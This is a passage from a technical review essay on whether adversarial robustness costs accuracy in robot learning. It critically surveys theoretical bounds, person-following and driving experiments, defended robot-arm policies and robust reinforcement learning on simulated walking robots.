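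*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives the data explanation some support. It concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that also work on new inputs, and it emphasises the amount of training data. If this is right, robot developers would be at a disadvantage, because a person has to spend time recording every demonstration.

Standard methods against overfitting recover part of the accuracy lost on unattacked inputs. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to TRADES. On SVHN, this reduced the loss relative to ordinary training from 4.0 points to 2.6 and raised robust accuracy from 54% to 62%. On CIFAR-10, the loss fell only from 8.3 points to 7.4. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current methods, but most of the CIFAR-10 loss remained after they added dropout.

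### Networks that are too small

Robustness may also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate a model's size to its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A low constant means that small changes to an image have small effects. For $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ and a model with $m$ parameters, they prove that any model which fits noisy training data closely has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

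$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{m}} .$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but the constant is then around $\sqrt{d}$, which is 100 for inputs with 10,000 dimensions. Reducing the constant to around 1 requires about $nd$ parameters, or 10,000 times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. The chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{L}$ fits $n$ random labels is therefore tiny, about $e^{-nd/\mathcal{L}^2}$. A model with $m$ parameters can represent about $e^m$ different functions. There is a realistic chance that one of them fits only if $m$ is at least about $nd/\mathcal{L}^2$, which rearranges to the formula.

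Bubeck and Sellke estimate that the law would require 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, though they call this estimate highly speculative. The networks that researchers were training for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to a billion parameters. On this view, ImageNet models were not yet both robust and accurate because they were too small.

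Several gaps remain between the law and that conclusion. The law concerns how closely a model fits its training data, and Bubeck and Sellke leave open how this relates to robust accuracy on new images. It also gives only a lower limit on the network size needed for robustness, so a large network isn't necessarily robust. Finally, it depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), others have since extended laws of this type from squared error to the losses common in classification. For robots, researchers can test the size explanation directly by making the policy's network larger.

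### A conflict in control itself

All of these arguments concern classifiers that look at one image and give one answer. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) found a conflict between accuracy and robustness in a moving system that estimates its position from a camera.

Their system keeps a running estimate of its state. At each step it predicts where it should be, compares this with the camera's reading, and corrects the prediction by some fraction of the difference. That fraction is called the gain. The higher the gain, the more the system relies on the camera rather than on its own prediction. The Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering, uses the gain that minimises the average error for a known level of camera noise.

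An invented example with a single number shows the conflict. Suppose the true position varies around the prediction with variance 1, and the camera's noise has variance $R$. With gain $K$, the mean squared error is

$$(1-K)^2 + K^2R ,$$

and its sensitivity to extra camera noise is $K^2$. If the noise variance is normally 1, the Kalman gain is 0.5.

| Gain | Sensitivity | Error at normal noise ($R = 1$) | Error at high noise ($R = 5$) |
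|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Kalman) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 0 (ignores the camera) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.3 makes the system less accurate in normal conditions but much more accurate in bad ones. At a gain of 0, the system ignores the camera, so the noise has no effect, but the system is not much use, like the robot that never moves.

Al Makdah and colleagues prove a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness for linear systems. Between the Kalman gain and a gain of zero, the lowest achievable sensitivity falls strictly as the permitted error rises. Reducing sensitivity below the Kalman filter's therefore reduces accuracy in normal conditions, however much data the designer has. In a simulated vehicle-tracking task, the controller with the Kalman filter followed its path more closely at the expected noise level, but a controller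 with a more robust filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times higher. The trade-off also appeared with noise that didn't follow a bell curve, taken from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather.

This is the strongest evidence that the conflict extends beyond classifiers, but it applies only indirectly to attacks on robot policies. Al Makdah and colleagues study a change in the camera's overall noise level and average over all the readings the camera could produce, whereas an attacker picks the single worst image. Their filter also has a fixed gain, so it can't respond to signs that the camera has become unreliable. A system that noticed the rain could lower its gain only while it rained and keep its accuracy on clear days.

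### A proposed limit for vision-language-action models

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, presents a theorem specifically about VLAs. The theorem uses mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The entropy $H(A)$ is the total uncertainty about $A$. Both are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Let $X$ be the clean observation, $\tilde X$ the attacked one and $\delta$ the attacker's change. Let $A^\star$ be the action an expert would take, $A_\pi$ the policy's action on the clean observation and $\tilde A_\pi$ its action under attack. Tai defines capability as $I(A^\star;A_\pi)$, the information that the policy's action carries about the expert's. Robustness is $I(A_\pi;\tilde A_\pi) - I(A_\pi;\delta)$, the information that the clean and attacked actions share, minus a correction for policies whose actions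 carry information about the attack. The theorem is

$$I(A^\star;A_\pi) + I(A_\pi;\tilde A_\pi) - I(A_\pi;\delta) \;\le\; H(A^\star) + I(X;\tilde X) .$$

The right-hand side is a budget: the uncertainty in the task plus the information about the clean observation that survives the attack.

The proof limits each term separately. Capability is at most $H(A^\star)$, because a policy can't reveal more about the expert's action than there is to know. For robustness, Tai uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. The policy computes its clean action from $X$ alone, so $I(A_\pi;\tilde X) \le I(X;\tilde X)$. It computes its attacked action from $\tilde X$ alone, so $I(A_\pi;\tilde A_\pi) \le I(A_\pi;\tilde X)$. Together these give $I(A_\pi;\tilde A_\pi) \le I(X;\tilde X)$. Adding the two limits gives the theorem, since the correction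 can only lower its left-hand side.

Tai's proof doesn't support the conclusion that any change of architecture must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. If one person can carry at most 20 kilograms and another at most 30, together they can carry at most 50, but either can pick something up without the other putting anything down. In Tai's own example of a policy that uses the whole budget, capability and robustness both reach their maximum. That policy copies its observation as its action, in a task where doing so is correct and the noise is random.

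The limit is also far higher than anything the models reach. For OpenVLA on LIBERO it is about 5,000 nats at an attack budget of 4/255. Tai derives a tighter limit by counting only the information that passes through the model's visual encoder, which gives 86 to 142 nats at 8/255. Measured capability is about 7.5 nats and measured robustness about 1.4, so both could rise several times over before reaching even the tighter limit. Capability is at 10% to 33% of its own maximum, depending on the suite. The limit therefore can't explain why a defence lowers clean success in these models. Tai also found no violations in 308 tests, but this adds little because the inequality is already proved.

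A more basic problem with this measure is that mutual information measures how strongly two actions are related, not whether they are the same. If an attack reversed every movement, so that the arm went left whenever it should go right, the clean and attacked actions would share all their information, but the robot would fail every task. Tai's results show signs of this problem. On the Spatial suite, as the attack budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255, the robustness score rose slightly, from 1.26 to 1.46 nats, while task success fell from five episodes in six to none.

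Tai also checks a second inequality, that robustness is never greater than capability, on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and a smaller model called SmolVLA. Here "capability" instead means the entropy of the policy's own clean actions, with no expert involved, so the inequality means only that attacked actions can't share more information with the clean actions than the clean actions contain. If anything, this counts against a trade-off, since the upper limit on robustness is higher for a policy with more varied actions. A robot that never moves would score zero on both measures, so in this respect they are better than the gap and some attack success rates. But a policy that made varied and useless movements could still score well.

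Tai proposes comparing different kinds of policy by the ratio of these two quantities. At an attack budget of 8/255 on the Spatial suite, OpenVLA scores 1.37 out of 7.54 (18%) and OpenVLA-OFT scores 2.16 out of 21.25 (10%). OpenVLA has the higher ratio despite its lower robustness score because its denominator is much smaller. Tai attributes the difference in denominators to how finely the models represent actions, not to how well they work. The ratio therefore has the same fault as the retained share, and the further problem that its denominator doesn't measure success.

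Two further diagnostics use the encoder version of the budget. The first estimates how much information could pass through the encoder, which takes about five minutes and doesn't require running an attack. The second compares this estimate with and without a defence to find where the defence acts. Compressing the images raised the estimate by 41 to 101 nats on the Spatial suite, while adversarial fine-tuning of the language model changed it by less than 9%. The comparison could help researchers understand a defence, but Tai warns against ranking defences by it.

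Neither diagnostic can detect a loss of ordinary skill. Tai's comparison of defences lists the same capability, 7.54 nats, for the undefended policy and all four defended ones. The unused part of the budget, which Tai calls slack and recommends reporting, doesn't track success consistently either. Higher slack went with lower success across clean and attacked runs on the four suites (correlation −0.84), but with higher success when Tai varied only the strength of the attack on one suite (+0.96). Each success rate came from six episodes, so both correlations are rough, but a developer couldn't tell from slack alone whether a robot had become better or worse.

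## What happened when robustly trained networks steered robots and simulated cars?

A drop in clean accuracy doesn't show how much worse a robot will behave. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) measured both accuracy and behavior on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person. The robot worked best with ordinary networks, although an attacker could fool them. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 networks with newer methods and reached much the same conclusion, although their best network was an exception.

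### A robot that follows a person

The operator switches the robot on and off with gestures. One network classifies camera images as "enable", "disable" or "idle" (no command). Once the robot is on, it tries to face the operator from about a metre away. A second network steers it using a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object in 541 directions. This network chooses whether to stay put or move forward or backward, either straight or to one side.

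For gesture recognition, Lechner and colleagues took ResNet50, an image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs, and retrained its last few layers on 1,825 images. They used adversarial training with attack budgets of 0, 1 and 2 steps out of 255 per pixel, where 0 means ordinary training. A two-step change could turn a stop command into a start command. They then ran the robot without any attacks in seven scenarios, such as direct sunlight or an operator wearing a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that switched it on or off without a command.

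| Budget in training | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clean accuracy on new images | Harmful misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

With budget 1, the classifier lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy, and the robot's harmful mistakes did not increase in number. With budget 2, the classifier lost 26.5 points, and the robot made nine times as many harmful mistakes.

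The second column shows that the budget-2 classifier wasn't robust either. According to the counts in the 2022 study, about 45% of the gesture images show "idle", so a classifier that always answered "idle" would get about 45% right under any attack. The budget-2 classifier got 32.5%, even though it was tested on images it had trained on. It lost a lot of clean accuracy and gained little or no robustness, so this looks more like failed training than a trade-off, possibly because the training could change only the last few layers and left the earlier ones as easy to fool as before.

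### Certified safety for the steering network

For the LiDAR network, Lechner and colleagues used a more general method that they call safety-domain training. Adversarial training protects a small neighbourhood around each training example. In safety-domain training, the designer instead marks out whole regions of possible inputs and specifies what the network may do there. With $k$ regions $D_i$ and permitted outputs $z_i$, the objective is

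$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x \in D_i} L(z_i, f_\theta(\tilde x)) .$$

The left term is the ordinary training loss. The right term is the worst loss anywhere in each region, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

The regions contained scans with something less than 20 centimetres in front of the robot, where the network was not allowed to drive forward. Safety level 0 was ordinary training. At level 1, the regions covered scans in which three neighbouring laser beams detected an object that close and the other beams read anything up to 3 metres. Level 2 required only one beam to detect a close object, and level 3 also let the other beams read up to 4 metres.

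Such a region contains too many scans to check one at a time, so Lechner and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network and calculates an upper limit on the loss. A low enough limit proves that no scan in the region can make the robot drive forward.

| Safety level | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy on new scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
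| 0 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 robot couldn't get around a group of boxes or down a narrow hallway. At level 2 it also failed to pass through a gate, and at level 3 it failed even the simplest scenario. The undefended network completed all seven scenarios, but an attacker who altered its scan could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

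Seven scenarios are too few to establish the smaller differences. If the level 0 and level 1 networks were equally good, both failures would fall at level 1 by chance about one time in four. The drop at level 3 is far too large to be chance. The failures are also consistent, since the stricter networks failed every scenario that a less strict one had failed.

The gesture classifier lost 5.6 points of accuracy and the robot behaved as well as before, but the steering network had a similar loss of 7.9 points and the robot failed two routes. Part of the reason is that many gesture errors have no effect. Misreading a gesture as "enable" changes nothing if the robot is already on, whereas every steering error goes straight to the motors. The effect on the robot also depends on where the errors occur.

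### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, using a threshold $\eta$ above which a loss counts as a mistake:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above $\eta$ when every other input within a small distance has a loss below it. The robot might misread one camera image and read the next one correctly.
- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every input, as when a robot always steers too far to the left.
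- A conditional error is a region of inputs where the average loss is above $\eta$, while the average outside it is below. The robot might drive well except when it is close to a wall.

Designers can deal with some kinds of error more easily than others. A controller that waited for several images to agree would ignore an isolated misreading, but it wouldn't filter out a conditional error, which lasts as long as the robot stays in the situation that triggers it.

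Lechner and colleagues class the gesture errors as transient because they occurred in all seven scenarios. They class the steering errors as conditional because the level 1 and level 2 robots failed only while driving forward, close to the edge of the protected regions. The evidence for the steering classification is better, because an error can occur in every scenario without being isolated. Showing that the gesture errors were isolated would require checking that the network got almost identical images right.

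### Does safety training push errors out of the protected region?

The study also includes a theorem. Let $D$ be all the protected regions together. After safety-domain training,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x \in D\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x \notin D\big] ,$$

so the average loss inside the regions is no higher than the average loss outside.

In the proof, training continues until the worst loss inside the regions is at most some threshold $\delta$, so the average loss inside can't exceed $\delta$. Lechner and colleagues then assume that the training loss is at least $\delta$ and that the loss on new data is at least as high. The average loss outside the regions must therefore be at least $\delta$.

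The theorem compares one network's loss on two sets of inputs, so it doesn't show that safety training makes a robot worse. Suppose ordinary training gave an average loss of 0.5 inside the regions and 0.4 outside, and safety training gave 0.1 inside and 0.3 outside. The theorem would hold, but the safety-trained network would have a lower average loss both inside and outside the regions.

The proof also depends heavily on the assumption about $\delta$, which the paper states too loosely. The paper assumes that $\delta$ is no higher than the total loss, which includes both terms of the objective, but the proof works only if $\delta$ is no higher than the ordinary term alone. If the ordinary term were 0.05 and the safety term 0.10, a threshold $\delta$ of 0.10 would meet the stated assumption, but the proof would fail. This could matter in practice because the level 1 network labelled 99.7%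 of its training scans correctly, so its ordinary loss was probably very small.

Another assumption is that the correct action for every scan inside a region matches the region's label. For this robot, the label covers four actions: staying put and the three backward moves. The certificate rules out driving forward, but the network could still stay put when it should back up to the left. A low safety loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on the correct action, even inside the region.

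The theorem applies only once training has made the protected regions safe, which it hadn't done for the gesture classifiers. Their protected regions were the small neighbourhoods around the training images, where the budget-1 classifier got only 52.0% of attacked images right. It got 92.8% of clean new images right, nearly all of which would lie outside those neighbourhoods.

In a further argument, Lechner and colleagues do compare safety training with ordinary training. They conclude that the added errors should lie near the edges of the protected regions. (The printed inequality for the distance is reversed, but the reasoning is clear.) The argument assumes that training on one input doesn't affect the network's performance on distant ones, and that retraining a network gives about the same errors. Under these assumptions, the network would treat a scan far from every protected region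 as it would after ordinary training.

The failures at levels 1 and 2 fit this. The level 3 network doesn't, because it mislabelled 43% of its own training scans and failed every scenario. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so a strict enough requirement on some inputs can change its behaviour on all of them.

The certification method may also explain part of the level 3 result. Level 3 differs from level 2 only in letting the other beams read up to 4 metres instead of 3, yet training accuracy fell from 97.1% to 57.3%. Interval bound propagation can overestimate the true worst loss, and wider ranges generally make the overestimate larger. The network may have lost accuracy because training enforced a stricter limit than the safety rule itself.

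A few lines of code could have given the robot the same guarantee without retraining, by checking whether a scan falls in a protected region and, if so, replacing "forward" with "stay". The undefended network would behave as before on every other scan. I therefore think the experiment is better evidence against this way of training than against safety guarantees in general.

### Larger networks on a simulated road

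By 2022, researchers had proposed several ways to reduce the clean cost of adversarial training, mostly after tests on standard image collections. Lechner and colleagues tried five of them on robot tasks:

- larger networks
- vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other
- smooth activation functions, which replace a sharp corner in each unit's response with a curve
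- changes to training settings, mainly a stronger penalty on large parameters, called weight decay
- adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's own parameters during training, in a direction that increases the loss

In the driving task, a network took a small camera image and predicted how sharply the road ahead curved. The researchers trained each type of network on a human driver's summer and winter recordings, with budgets from 0 to 8, then let it drive in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded data. Each pairing of network type and budget got 400 runs, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and night. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. There were no attacks in the simulation, so the test measured only how much robust training hurt ordinary driving.

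Most of the ordinarily trained networks drove all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. At high adversarial training budgets, no network drove safely. The two that performed best under heavy adversarial training were a larger convolutional network, with 7.7 million parameters instead of 440,000, and a vision transformer with 2.0 million. This fits the argument that robustness needs more parameters, though the transformer's design may also have helped. Stronger weight decay helped only at low budgets, and smooth activations made the driving worse.

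The autumn and night runs tested conditions that none of the networks had trained on. No adversarially trained network could handle them, and this was clearest in autumn. Ordinary training gave the best driving across all four conditions. A developer who measures clean success only in familiar weather can therefore underestimate how much a defence harms driving. Adversarial training had taught these networks to ignore changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, but a change of season alters the image by far more, and in different ways.

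A later driving study found that adversarial training made much larger systems perform worse when they were not under attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, retrained two networks, UniAD and VAD, that turn camera images into a planned path. Their method adds adversarial noise to the images and between the parts of the network. The figures below give the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds, so lower is better. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

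| Network | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | AutoAttack, undefended | AutoAttack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 1.28 m | 2.55 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD | 0.73 m | 1.08 m | 1.35 m | 1.24 m |

The defence raised UniAD's error by 0.20 metres without an attack and lowered it by 0.77 metres under one. VAD lost more than it gained, as its error rose by 0.35 metres without an attack and fell by only 0.11 metres under one. Ordinary adversarial training raised both models' errors without an attack by more than the defence did, to between 1.38 and 1.46 metres for UniAD and between 1.14 and 1.28 metres for VAD.

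The VAD results need some caution. Under one of the other attacks, the defended network's error was 0.89 metres, lower than its error without an attack, so at least that attack was weak. These distances also don't show whether a car would have left the road.

### The gesture classifier again

Lechner and colleagues also returned to the gesture classifier, this time retraining all of its layers and comparing three sizes of ResNet with three sizes of vision transformer (ViT). To imitate real use, they tested the networks on 459 new photographs, taken separately from the original ones. They trained each version five times and reported the average. The table shows some of the results, with "AWP" standing for adversarial weight perturbation.

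| Network and training | Clean accuracy (new test photographs) | Robust accuracy (validation images, budget 8) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, budget 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet50, budget 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ResNet101, ordinary | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| ResNet101, budget 8 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| ViT-Small, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Small, budget 4 with AWP | 85.5% | 58.3% |
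| ViT-Large, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, budget 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| ViT-Large, budget 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large, budget 8 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The two accuracy columns were measured on different photographs, and the validation images come from the same source as the training images. A network can therefore score higher under attack than without one, and the difference between the columns means very little.

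ResNet50 shows the usual pattern, in which clean accuracy falls a lot with each gain in robustness. ResNet101 at budget 8 gained 40 points of robust accuracy, but its output no longer seems to depend on the image. "Idle" makes up 41% of the test photographs and about 45% of the original images, so a network that always predicted "idle" would get almost exactly these scores.

By contrast, ViT-Large with weight perturbation scored 3.0 points higher on clean photographs and 68.9 points higher under attack than the same network after ordinary training. The clean improvement could be chance, given how much the scores varied between training runs, but there is no sign that the network got worse on clean photographs. ViT-Large did about as well on clean photographs after training at budgets 1 and 2. A network with 304 million parameters and fewer than 2,000 training images can easily overfit, and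 adversarial training may have reduced the overfitting. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when data were scarce.

However, a developer could choose ViT-Small instead of ViT-Large. It was the best ordinary network, with 94.1% clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Compared with ViT-Small, the defended network is 5.2 points less accurate on clean images and 88.9 points more accurate under attack. On those figures, it would make fewer mistakes overall than ViT-Small only if attackers altered more than about 6% of the images the robot sees.

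Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the benefit by an order of magnitude. They describe the benefit in one place as the improvements from the newer methods, which they put at single digits, and in another as the robustness that adversarial training provides. The ViT-Large results contradict both versions of the claim. At budget 8, weight perturbation raised the model's clean accuracy by 41.7 points and its robust accuracy by 31.7, and the robustness it gained over ViT-Small was 17 times the clean accuracy it lost. The conclusion fits the driving test much better, and the paper says that combining several methods might eventually close the gap.

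This network was the best of 42 combinations of network and training, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers attacked it only with a fast method that developers often use in adversarial training, and a stronger attack might have lowered the 89.7%.

No one tested ViT-Large on the robot either. The 2022 study cites the earlier experiment when it says a classifier needs above 90% validation accuracy for acceptable behaviour. But that experiment tested only three classifiers, and showed that 92.8% was good enough and 71.9% was not. ViT-Large's 88.9% falls between the two and was measured on a different set of photographs, so its behaviour on a robot is hard to predict.

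The newer methods helped the LiDAR network less. The widest version, with 5.7 million parameters instead of 360,000, averaged 85.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training, 78.7% at safety level 1 and 53.9% at level 3. Smooth activations and weight decay mostly made the certified networks worse. No certified version averaged above 80%, which Lechner and colleagues treat as the minimum for acceptable driving. At least one individual network must have scored above 80%, because five scores averaging 78.7% couldn't otherwise have the reported spread of 3.4 points. The 80% minimum is rough, since in the earlier experiment 84.7% was enough for every scenario and 76.8% was not.

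### Later tests on physical robots

Nobody seems to have repeated the person-following experiment. Later studies have tested defended policies on robot arms, but several omit the figure that would show whether the defense lowers task success when there is no attack.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a defence that keeps a policy's attention on the relevant parts of the image. On a real arm with a printed patch in view, average success over three tasks rose from 23.0% with no defence to 40.7% with adversarial fine-tuning and 65.0% with the new method. Each single-task figure comes from 100 trials. The undefended policy succeeded in 72.0% of clean trials, but the researchers report no clean trials for either defended policy. If the patch never raises a policy's success rate, the new method can reduce clean success by at most 7.0 points and adversarial fine-tuning by at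 most 31.3 points, which leaves room for a serious loss with adversarial fine-tuning.

In the physical tests in their study of transferred defences, Zhang and colleagues also don't report how well the defended policy performs without an attack. Adversarial fine-tuning raised a real arm's success rate under attack from 20.3% to 48.5%, but the only success rate they give without an attack is 68.0%, for the undefended policy.

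*RobustVLA* (2025) reports no loss of success in trials without disturbance, where both the ordinary and the robust policies completed four tasks on a physical arm every time. On one of those tasks under disturbance, the robust policy succeeded in 92.5% of trials and the ordinary one in 37.5%. The disturbances included noise, changed lighting and misheard instructions, but not patches optimised to defeat the policy. Because every policy scored 100% without disturbance, the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a modest loss of skill.

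Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) report the clearest loss on a physical robot in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. They defended SmolVLA, a small VLA, against coloured spotlights by training it on images with randomly altered colours, brightness and sharpness, which takes less computation than searching for the worst case. In simulation, the spotlight had almost no effect on the defended policy. Clean success changed by less than two points on two LIBERO suites but fell from 58.4% to 50.2% on the Long suite.

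A real arm then had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. Clean success fell from 78.8% with the undefended policy to 48.8% with the defended one, while success under the spotlight rose from 21.3% to 37.5%. The defended policy completed 39 of its 80 clean trials and picked up the wrong ball in 37, so it was choosing a colour more or less at random. The undefended policy had picked up the wrong ball twice.

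This is a conditional error in Lechner's sense, since the robot did badly only where colour mattered. On a task that didn't depend on colour, the defended policy did at least as well as the undefended one when there was no attack, and the defence raised success under the spotlight from 0% to 67.5%. The simulated tasks had hidden the problem because the policy could solve them without using colour. When Watanabe and colleagues turned the simulated images grey, the defended policy succeeded about as often as before, while the undefended one almost always failed.

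A second version of the training avoided this loss by altering brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but not hue. On the red and blue balls, the resulting policy succeeded in 95.0% of clean trials and 88.8% of trials under the spotlight, beating the undefended policy in both conditions.

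## Does robust training cost simulated walking robots their ordinary reward?

The networks that steered cars and read gestures learned from recorded examples. Simulated walking robots mostly learn by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The training algorithm then makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward.

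Since 2020, researchers have tested robust training on mostly the same few simulated robots, usually reporting results both with and without an attack. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs, Ant has four legs, and Humanoid is built like a person. All of them earn reward mainly by moving forward. The studies report the average total reward per episode because an episode has no pass mark. This average is called clean reward when there is no attack and attacked reward when there is one.

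### An attacker who changes only the observations

Most of this work uses the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. At each step, an attacker $\nu$ replaces the policy's observation of the robot's true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a set $B(s)$ of similar observations. The policy chooses its action based on the false observation, but the robot moves from its true state. For example, if an attacker shifts a car's GPS reading a metre to the left, the car's true position doesn't change, but the car steers as if it were a metre further left and may hit a wall.

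For the walking robots, an observation is a list of positions and speeds, 11 numbers for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid. The attacker can shift each number by up to 0.075 on a normalised scale.

Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing under attack, because the attacker can always make it choose the wrong action. A policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some reward. They also prove that under the strongest attack there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

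Their defence penalises the policy for acting differently on similar observations. It adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. The policy runs as usual, and the computer records the states it visits.
2. For each state, the computer looks for the permitted false observation that changes the policy's action most. One version searches for it directly. The "convex" version calculates an upper limit on the change instead.
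3. The computer adds the size of that change to the quantity that training minimises.

With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy draws each part $i$ of its action from a bell curve with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The full objective is then

$$L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_i \frac{\big(\mu_i(\hat s)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2} .$$

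The added term, called a regulariser, resembles the right-hand term in TRADES. A robot that did the same thing in every state would incur no penalty, so only the ordinary reward term keeps the policy useful. The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The justification is a theorem that limits the reward an attacker can take away to a constant times the largest difference in action probabilities, measured from 0 to 1. This limit is very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the constant is about 20,000, while the most a policy could earn is 100. The limit is therefore useful only when the difference is below about 0.005, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

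### A useless policy with a high retained share

Zhang and colleagues compared the regulariser with naive adversarial training, in which an attacker falsifies the observations while the policy is learning. The table shows their results for Hopper, where the attacked reward is the reward under the strongest of five attacks.

| Hopper policy | Clean reward | Attacked reward | Gap | Retained share |
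|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3,168 | 734 | 2,434 | 23% |
| Naive adversarial training, all steps | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 59% |
| Regularised, search version | 3,523 | 1,403 | 2,120 | 40% |
| Regularised, convex version | 3,704 | 1,224 | 2,480 | 33% |

Naive adversarial training produced a robot that could hardly move, yet it has the smallest gap between ordinary and attacked reward and retains the highest share of its reward under attack. The convex version earns more than the undefended policy both with and without an attack, but its gap is slightly larger. Here the attacked reward alone would have been enough to identify the useless policy, because 3.6 is far below 734.

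The other two robots show the same pattern.

| Policy | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, attacked | Humanoid, clean | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4,620 | 914 | 5,271 | 884 |
| Naive adversarial training, all steps | −113 | −115 | 141 | 113 |
| Regularised, search version | 4,912 | 2,468 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Regularised, convex version | 4,487 | 2,076 | 6,401 | 4,690 |

On Humanoid, the naively trained policy again retains a larger share of its reward than the convex version, 80% against 73%. On Walker2d, the naively trained policy retains slightly more than 100% because both of its rewards are negative, which makes the ratio meaningless.

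*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for such failures. If the attack in training is too strong, the policy can't solve the task at all and gets no reward to learn from. An attack can block learning especially easily when the robot has not yet learned to stand.

The regulariser lowered clean reward only slightly, if at all, in these tests. The convex version lowered clean reward on Walker2d by 133 points, about 3%. With another learning algorithm, DDPG, it lowered Hopper's clean reward from 3,302 to 3,128 but raised its reward under attack from 606 to 1,202. It also made a simulated arm slightly less accurate at reaching a target. But on Ant and Walker2d, the DDPG version earned far more clean reward than the undefended policy.

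### Learned attackers and worst-case estimates

A year later, the same group reported a much larger loss. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train attackers, giving each one the negative of the robot's reward. Earlier attacks had made Ant and HalfCheetah stop, but these made them run backwards. On HalfCheetah, the regularised policy earned 3,028 under the strongest attack, compared with −660 for the undefended policy. But its clean reward was 3,632, about half the undefended policy's 7,117. At the largest weight $\kappa$ tested, Hopper's clean reward fell to 1,436.

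Their own method, ATLA, trains the robot and a learned attacker in turns, keeping each fixed while the other improves. The best version also keeps the regulariser and gives the policy a memory of past observations, which helps because a single false observation may not reveal the true state.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces WocaR-RL, which trains policies without a learned attacker. For each state, it calculates the range of actions that a false observation could provoke. A second network learns to estimate the total reward if an attacker forced the worst of those actions at every step. Training favours actions that score well on both this worst-case estimate and the ordinary one, and it applies the regulariser most strongly in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

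Liang and colleagues tested all of these methods under five attacks, including PA-AD, a newer learned attack. Each cell below gives the clean reward, then the lowest reward under attack.

| Robot | Undefended | Regularised | ATLA with regulariser | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
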